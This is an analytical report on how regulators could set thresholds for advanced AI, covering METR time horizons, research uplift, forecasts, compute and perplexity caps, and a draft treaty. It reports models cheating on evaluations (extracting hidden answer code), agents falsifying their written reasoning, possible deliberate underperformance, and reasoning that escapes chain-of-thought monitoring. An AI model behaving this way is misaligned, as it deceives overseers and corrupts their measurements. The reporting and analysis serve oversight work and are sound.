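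Success rates are more informative. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. These tasks are much messier than METR's, and researchers choose which ones to delegate, so the rate would change if they delegated more ambitious ones.

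Staff surveys are weaker evidence still. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the survey in an Anthropic risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a literal fourfold gain very unlikely. AI would have to be as useful as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including time spent thinking and in meetings.

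METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave each person eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study was a pilot with a single task whose result a computer could score. Because it compared two AI models, it does not show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

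In early November METR, which had seen internal information, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, since research also depends on computing power.

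This estimate comes closest to what a regulator would want to know, but outsiders cannot check it. Newsroom America described METR's report as heavily redacted, and Naam complains that Anthropic had the most compelling evidence removed.

METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's newest model shows why full automation is a poor trigger for restrictions. In September, METR (2026) judged from tests and company information that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step forward on checkable tasks but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. A rule triggered only by full automation would not yet apply to Anthropic, even if AI had already nearly doubled the company's pace. METR had already faulted Anthropic's risk report in May for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

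### Why a test can miss the threshold

AI ability is uneven across tasks. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, found a speed-up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can mark the answers and companies can therefore train models directly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. AI might therefore automate most AI research while still failing at office work, in which case the danger would come before AGI on any broad definition.

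Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Once models pass nearly every task, a benchmark can no longer separate a strong model from a much stronger one. Replacing it is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost over a million dollars. Models may have improved further by the time the new tasks are ready.

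Failing a test does not prove that a model lacks the ability being tested. The testers may have given it poor tools or too little computation. METR tries different set-ups on a small group of tasks before the full test, and the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. A skilled user with several months may still find a better way to use the model. A pass therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but a regulator who wants to declare a model safe needs an upper bound.

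When models cheat on tests, their scores are harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted runs with cheating. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, so cheating has probably inflated the top end of the trend.

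A model that recognises a test could also do badly on purpose. This would matter more if high scores triggered restrictions, because developers too would then have a reason to want low ones. Evaluators can partly check for this by reading the model's written reasoning. METR did so for GPT-5, with AI doing much of the reading, and judged deliberate underperformance unlikely (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The method depends on the written record being honest, and some agents in the July incident falsified theirs.

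Finally, the most capable models are usually available only inside the companies that build them. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, but the public didn't see them until 9 November, after Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

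### Has AGI already arrived?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued in Noema magazine in October 2023 that AGI was already here. They saw the decisive step as the move from systems built for one task to models that can attempt almost any task described to them. They compared the models of the time to ENIAC, the 1945 computer, which was slow and unreliable but already general-purpose. Later models have strengthened their case by correcting many of the early flaws without changing the basic design.

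The best reply is that a general intelligence learns from experience. An educated adult knows far more about a job after six months in it, but GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories. Reynolds points out that very long context windows and lookups in external files obscure this gap in many models. Evidence from late 2026 shows a second gap, in judgment. METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed, and Epoch AI would not yet accept work of the best models' quality from an employee.

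Both sides have the facts roughly right but disagree about what "AGI" means. If it means a single system that can attempt nearly any intellectual task, it has existed for several years. Under a more demanding definition, the system must match capable humans at nearly all such tasks, and tests on real work show that none does yet. If a statute restricted "AGI" without defining it, any developer could adopt the more demanding definition and continue working.

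### What forecasters expect, and how they have done

On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts. Every contributor to the update now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. The term means, roughly, the point at which a company would rather give up all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if it could hire the best people in the world. The contributors give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

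Lifland and colleagues tried several methods. Extending the recent pace of progress gives July or September 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to futures that match METR's estimate for Anthropic, gives February 2027. The closeness of these dates is less reassuring because several of the methods use the same few months of data from one company, and METR's report was the biggest single influence on the group. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update in a hurry and warn that it may contain errors.

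Forecasters have erred in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Progress then exceeded their expectations. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be accelerating progress as much as METR's estimate now implies.

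Others have also erred in both directions. In January 2026 Cotra expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after Opus 4.6 had scored about 12 hours, she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. Some expectations for 2025 had been too high. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably compelling arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, when GPT-5 managed a little over two. The forecasts that missed in 2026 mostly underestimated progress, which is a reason to take forecasts of short timelines seriously, though a rule should not depend on any one of them.

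### Setting a threshold anyway

Regulators can allow for error by setting the trigger below the level they want to avoid. Suppose, for illustration, that this level is a horizon of 167 hours. If measured horizons may be too low by a factor of 2.3, the trigger has to be about 73 hours. If regulators then need six months to act and the horizon doubles every 129 days, it will grow 2.6-fold before they do, so the trigger has to be about 28 hours. The benchmark-based estimate that Naam disputes put frontier models at 26.7 hours on 1 September. That figure is for 80% reliability, and the horizon at 50% would be longer, so on that estimate the trigger has already passed. A modest measurement error and an ordinary government delay can therefore quickly use up the available warning.

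Using several indicators protects against the failure of any one of them. A rule could combine a time horizon, agents' success on real research tasks, the amount of human intervention they need and the overall pace of progress. If every indicator has to pass its limit, a developer can avoid the rule by keeping one within its limit, and a model with a single large gap in its abilities will not trigger it. If one is enough, the rule will catch more dangerous models but also raise more false alarms. A sensible compromise is to let any single indicator trigger closer inspection and to require further evidence before stopping work. Compute and perplexity could serve as additional indicators that do not depend on a set of tasks.

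Only the companies have most of these figures. OpenAI says that it and its competitors should be required to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned on 30 November that AI development might soon involve "little or no human at all". The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), attributes this view to conversations with the country's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Without access to the companies' internal data, even a well-designed threshold would trigger only after a developer chose to report that its model was close.

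## Could a single number mark the line?

Testing a model on long tasks takes weeks, and a company can dispute the choice of tasks. Two simpler quantities, training compute and perplexity, could mark a legal limit instead. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed it as a basis for limits that all leading developers would share.

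### Counting training compute

The rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token is usually written C ≈ 6ND, with C for the total, N for the weights (also called parameters) and D for the tokens. The 6 comes from three steps that the computer carries out for each weight at each token:

1. It multiplies the weight by an input and adds the product to a running total, which feeds into the prediction. That takes two operations.
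2. It compares the prediction with the real next token and works out how the error depends on the input, so that it can pass a correction back to earlier parts of the network. That takes two more.
3. It works out how the error depends on the weight itself, so that it can adjust the weight. That takes another two.

For a model with 10¹¹ weights and 2 × 10¹² tokens of training data, the training compute C is 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model with a fifth of the weights and five times the data has the same training compute but costs a fifth as much to run.

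The formula is approximate because it leaves out some of the computation that relates distant tokens to each other, which grows with the length of the text. Many current models also use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, and for these N should count only the weights in use. A legal definition that counted all the weights could overstate such a model's compute tenfold.

Lawmakers have mostly used two thresholds for training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked, required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP, and California and New York later used the same figure. Neither threshold marks a known point at which models become dangerous. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the European threshold covered the best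 models of 2023, while the American one was set above them for the next generation.

Compute is attractive as a threshold because a company can calculate it before training starts, while a model's abilities can be tested only once the model exists. High thresholds also spare universities and small companies. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would need about 12 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and nearly four months to reach 10²⁶.

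### Why a fixed compute cap erodes

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, through better data, network designs and training methods. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years C FLOP can achieve what first needed C × gᵗ. For example, if efficiency triples every year, 10²⁴ FLOP can achieve after two years what first needed 9 × 10²⁴.

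Tripling may be too low an estimate. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve after two years what first took 3.6 × 10²⁵, and after three years what first took 2.2 × 10²⁶, which is past the American line. A weakness of the estimate is that developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks.

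A regulator could keep lowering the cap. To hold capability at the level that 10²⁶ FLOP produces today, the cap would have to fall within two years to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ if efficiency triples each year, or to about 2.8 × 10²⁴ if it grows sixfold each year. Any treaty built on such a cap would require inspectors to watch many more projects, which would be smaller and easier to hide. The regulator would also need to know how fast efficiency is growing, and much of the relevant research is secret.

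Post-training weakens the cap further because 6ND covers only pretraining. In reinforcement learning (RL), an important method of post-training, a model makes many attempts at a problem and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores. A law can add this computation to the total, as California's does, but a FLOP of RL may not add the same amount of capability as a FLOP of pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with a greater focus on RL and with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. This timing is consistent with RL being the cause but doesn't prove it.

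Running a model takes about 2N FLOP per token, because it needs only the first of the three steps. The model with 10¹¹ weights would have to produce 6 × 10¹² tokens to use as much computation as its training did. A company running thousands of agents around the clock could use that much, and none of it would count towards a training threshold, however much the extra reasoning helped. Aguirre's separate cap on FLOP per second is an attempt to limit this computation too.

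### What perplexity measures

Perplexity depends on the result of pretraining rather than the resources used. A company that finds a more efficient training method will get a better score from the same compute, so efficiency gains don't weaken a perplexity limit the way they weaken a compute cap. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who for this reason considered perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

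To calculate it, testers take text that the model has never seen and check, at each position, what probability the model gave to the token that really came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model has read the first three words and gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, that token contributes −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. At 10% it would contribute 2.30. The average over all n tokens is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss:

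L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Perplexity and log-perplexity are easy to confuse. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI's "perplexity scores" had fallen from about 0.99 to under 0.8. Perplexity cannot be lower than 1, the score for perfect prediction, so these figures must be log-perplexities. The table converts the main ones. Its third column is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

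| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Mean probability of the correct token | Model or event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% | GPT-4o |
| 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% | GPT-4.5 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Models begin to solve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | OpenAI expects further new capabilities |

Small reductions in log-perplexity add up over a long text. A reduction of 0.07 raises the probability a model gives each correct token by about 7% on average, which multiplies the probability of a correct 100-token passage by e⁷, or about 1,100.

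### What Pachocki proposed

OpenAI had kept its scores private since at least 2019. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki published those from GPT-3.5 onwards, although competitors can use them to see where the company stands. He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. The equivalence is exact in theory: the better a model predicts a file, the fewer bits a program needs to store it. If new abilities come mainly from better compression, it should be possible to anticipate them from the loss even when nobody knows which tests to run.

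The record partly supports this. New abilities did appear as the score fell: first fluent conversation, later expert-level cybersecurity, and then results on open mathematical problems. But the score did not show which abilities to expect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. Pachocki doesn't claim to know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70 either. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Pachocki adds that developers may not be testing for those capabilities today.

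Pachocki also expects safety checks to get worse as the score improves, because models will more often recognise that they are being tested and chain-of-thought monitoring will degrade. This is now the main way of supervising models, and it involves people or other models reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross the first until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

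Pachocki listed four problems with the measure himself, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, summarise:

- Scores from different companies are hard to compare.
- The score is detached from the tests that would tell a company what to do.
- It leaves out improvements made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows its floor. Some of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect model, and the lowest achievable loss is unknown.

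OpenAI has also acknowledged that its chart is based on a small sample of text. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the sample is internal code that OpenAI keeps out of training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact, because recent models train more on code and so have an advantage on a test made of code.

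Losses are hard to compare across companies because each company splits text into tokens in its own way, and the loss is an average per token. If two models predict a file equally well but one splits it into 30% more tokens, its loss will be 0.58 when the other's is 0.76. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an uncorrected limit on loss would put Anthropic's models much closer to the line. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, compared 19 models on the same text and found that differences in tokenisation could shift measured perplexity by up to 21.6%. Testers can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, an adjustment that OpenAI staff called easy.

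### Limits relative to people

Eight days after Pachocki's post, Altman and Brockman included the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want proof of safeguards at each threshold and "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", as quoted by Downes. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They give no number for the first threshold. According to Constantin, they say it should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

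Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". The comparison is misleading because an IQ score ranks a person against other people, while perplexity does not compare a model with people. A loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's code does not show whether a model is above or below human level. People are also poor at guessing the next token, so giving them the same test would not provide a useful reference point. Setting limits relative to human ability would require measuring what models and people can do, which involves the same difficulties of choosing tasks that perplexity was supposed to avoid.

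Monitorability is the more useful part of the proposal, and some evidence links it to perplexity. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects results showing that models with better pretraining scores can do more work without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. A limit on perplexity would therefore have a purpose separate from limiting general capability, because it could stop companies from building models that leave most of their reasoning unwritten before anyone has another way to monitor them. The same post warns that changes to a network's design can also increase hidden reasoning, so a perplexity score would not catch every case.

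### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), in which he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

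oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists three drawbacks that Kaplan sees in using loss as the basis for a limit. Loss misses gains from RL. Companies can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. A cap on loss would also push development towards RL, which could be more dangerous.

Kaplan supports the first objection with scores on an internal index of capability, on which higher is better.

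| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

The strongest evidence against using perplexity alone is that a limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

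Anthropic's models were gaining about 15.5 points a year on its internal scale before the acceleration of 2026, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. If Kaplan used the same scale, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about 17 months of progress at that rate, which post-training and extra reasoning added with almost no change in loss. Outsiders can't reproduce the scores, which rest partly on Anthropic's internal benchmarks, but OpenAI's own chart supports the general point. It shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as Don't Worry About the Vase notes, though some of the similarity may come from a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens.

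The third objection is harder to assess. RL rewards models for high scores, and the agents in the July incident made extreme efforts to satisfy a scoring program, so a shift towards RL could well produce more behaviour of that kind. But draganover's evidence suggests that better pretraining also makes models harder to supervise, because they can do more without writing it down. A cap would reduce the second danger but might increase the first, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes a further drawback that Anthropic raised: companies could spend the time under a cap finding better ways to train.

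Kaplan would use several measures together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. His second and third measures are closer to the danger he describes than perplexity is, but they are much harder to quantify.

### How much a perplexity cap would slow progress

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov of the research group Aether tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. He studied models whose weights anyone can download, because he needed to run their base models, the versions that existed before post-training. He found 19 reasoning models with a known base model and a score on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI). They were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and a trillion weights.

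Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity on text that is newer than the training data of any of the models, and corrected for differences in tokenisation. He then fitted a straight-line relationship:

ECI score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

Among models with equal perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (the coefficient c, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so the rise at equal perplexity was 52% as large (95% interval 35% to 75%). The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores.

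If the result carries over to the leading companies, a perplexity cap would roughly halve the pace of progress, so models under the cap would take nearly two years to make one year's progress. The interval for the reduction runs from a quarter to about two-thirds.

The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or a mixture of other texts, which weakens Ord's objection to OpenAI's use of code. Restricting the sample to one company's models changed the estimate more, though 52% stayed within the margin of error. But the sample is small, and models from the same company are not independent. Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for his machine. The date coefficient includes everything that improved over time apart from perplexity, including any training aimed at the benchmarks.

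Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models, and a cap would change the conditions he measured. Companies would move researchers and chips from pretraining to post-training, which could push progress above 52% of the old pace. Progress could also fall below that if post-training soon stops improving a fixed base model. Larsen and colleagues lean towards the first, more worrying possibility. They think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then get around the cap.

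OpenAI's history suggests that a cap's effect also depends heavily on when it is introduced. A cap at GPT-4's level in 2023 would hardly have slowed the company until late 2025, because most of its progress in that period came from sources other than pretraining. Its pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a cap would restrict the company much more today.

### Gaming the score

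To stay within a perplexity limit, a company needs its model to look bad at prediction. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to every token that contains one. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, although it may do everything else very well.

An inspector would notice that at once. Subtler methods include making the model systematically underconfident. If it spreads its probabilities more evenly but keeps them in the same order, its loss gets worse while the token it ranks first stays the same. An inspector could reverse this by rescaling the probabilities. Training data chosen to damage the score would be harder to counteract, and some changes would be ambiguous, since a company might have good technical reasons to train its models to predict several tokens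 at once, for example. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit needs either good faith or competent auditors who can read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain a model to bring out abilities that its developer has hidden.

Larsen and colleagues also worry that a cap on finished models would let companies keep discovering better training methods that they cannot yet use. If the cap were loosened or broken, capability could jump most of the way back to its old trend. Thieves could also use the discoveries sooner. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, but they would like it much more if it also restricted research into more efficient pretraining.

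### A use for each number

Compute works best as a trigger for inspection, because it identifies the few projects large enough to matter before they begin, and a mistake leads only to an unnecessary visit. It works poorly as a permanent ceiling on capability, because a fixed limit becomes ten times as permissive in about 15 months at the rate of efficiency gains Epoch AI estimates.

Perplexity is better suited to stopping a particular training run. Developers track the loss while a model trains, so they could halt when it reaches an agreed value, and more efficient methods would only get them there sooner. The model would also need new tests after each round of post-training, because o3 gained its lead over GPT-4.5 through post-training. Neither number can define AGI or superintelligence, and a statute that used one as a definition would sometimes ban a less capable model while allowing a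 more capable one.

A common perplexity limit also needs a common test. Pachocki told MIT Technology Review in an interview published on 7 December that "we must establish a stopping point", but each company now scores itself on its own private code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble a shared dataset fairly easily. The third party would have to keep the text secret, because a model trained on it would get a lower loss without being more capable. It would also need access to each company's base models before post-training, which companies rarely show to outsiders.

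## What would a treaty that halts development contain?

Someone must set a limit on AI development, enforce it and eventually decide that it can end. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to write such rules into a treaty. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It contains fifteen articles and a long commentary. The researchers offer the text as an example, describe its numbers as best guesses and accept that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

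The agreement would ban superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains above its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A company would therefore know when it was in breach, which the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence left unclear. Scher and colleagues also want the halt to come before any AGI that could automate AI research, because they fear such a system would trigger rapid, uncontrollable gains.

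### Two governments in charge

The United States and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council, which would act by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would keep the registers, monitor training and update the technical definitions. The body's head could change a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could join the treaty and might take part in some Council debates, but they would have no vote unless the Council admitted them. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who leads in AI, and that a small council can revise the rules faster.

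A short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the Council's approval by consensus, so either power could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries check compliance through their own intelligence services and receive everything the technical body learns.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes how the two governments could agree to these terms gradually. They would first jointly promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would negotiate binding caps later.

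### The caps, applied to DeepSeek-V3

The treaty mainly limits training computation. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, which has a lower cap.

| Training computation | Pretraining a new model | Post-training, including further training of older models |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed | Allowed |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
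| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

A developer seeking approval for a training run would have to show the technical body all its code and training data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to agree in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

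DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The treaty would ban training it from scratch, because that is three times the cap, but would still allow people to run the existing model, because nobody can recall its published weights. Anyone could use up to 10²² FLOP to improve it without approval, and up to 10²³ with approval.

DeepSeek's next step, turning V3 into the reasoning model R1, would probably have been illegal under the treaty. Scher and colleagues put R1's total training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The totals for V3 and R1 are both rough, but the difference between them is about ten times the post-training cap. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would also have been over the limit.

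The 10²⁴ cap is a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the threshold used in California and New York. Scher and colleagues use computation only as a stand-in for capability. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends low caps on the ground that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs. The low cap also leaves a margin for more efficient training, though some of that margin has gone. If efficiency triples every year, the rate assumed in the draft, a model trained up to the cap in December 2026 could outperform DeepSeek-V3, released two years earlier.

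### Registering the chips

Members would have to declare every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At realistic but optimistic settings, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so an undeclared cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues consider two years long enough to deter most violators. The post-training cap is easier to break in secret, because the same cluster would reach 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days.

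Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, register them and place them in facilities open to inspection. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction. Owners would keep their property, and large data centres could stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a shared facility and use it remotely.

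The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic for the smallest clusters. Under the draft's own timetable, authorities would monitor all clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100. Finding clusters of 16 to 100 H100s would take up to two years.

Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty should track down old chips even if new production will soon exceed the existing stock, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration, since each power would assume that the other was hiding chips.

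Scher and colleagues' treaty leaves large clusters in existence so that people can go on using today's AI. However, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ cap in under three hours, so other countries would have very little time to react if its government abandoned the treaty. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the warning to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues are optimistic that inspections backed by a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

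### What would stay legal

Most of what people now do with AI could continue:

- Companies could keep offering existing chatbots and other existing models from monitored data centres.
- Anyone could train small models, below 10²² FLOP, without telling the authorities.
- Researchers could build AI for specific uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling or industrial robots.
- The technical body could exempt some projects, such as self-driving cars and safety evaluations, even from the 10²⁴ cap.
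- Gaming computers and consoles would fall far below the limit for registration.

The draft's permission to keep running existing models is its most outdated part. Scher and colleagues wrote it for the models of mid-2025, which did not seem capable enough to advance AI research much on their own. They warned that once a model could substantially automate AI development, controls on training would no longer be enough and governments would need more invasive controls on use. METR's November estimate for Anthropic suggests that this point is close or has already passed. A treaty signed now would need rules about what today's best models may work on, most of which are not in the draft.

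### Banning research

The caps would not hold for long if researchers kept finding ways to do more with less computation. The draft therefore restricts four kinds of work:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capability or dramatically cut the computation it needs;
- methods for spreading training across many small sites, or for otherwise getting round the caps;
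- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the technical body would decide which of this work could continue under supervision and which had to stop. Members could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. Each country would have an agency to enforce the ban, with penalties strong enough to deter people. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

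They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but give three reasons for making an exception. First, ordinary progress would eventually make home computers powerful enough to be dangerous, and governments could not monitor those without intolerable intrusion. Second, some advances come suddenly. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. Third, a completely different approach to AI might need so few chips that the caps would not restrict it.

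The closest precedent for a ban on AI research is American nuclear secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. Courts have not settled whether this is compatible with freedom of speech, because the government dropped a case in 1979 that might have decided it. Such a ban would raise the same question on a much larger scale, since far more people already know how to train a model than ever knew how to build a bomb.

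The ban's scope would also be unclear. "Significantly" and "dramatically" have no agreed meaning here, so researchers would depend on rulings from the technical body. The ban could also restrict some safety research, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions better often makes it more useful too. The exemption for safety evaluations might not cover this research.

Enforcement relies heavily on monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. These headcounts were more meaningful in 2025, before AI agents, which can't be tracked through an employer, did so much of the work. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary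 hardware could escape notice while working on an alternative to current methods.

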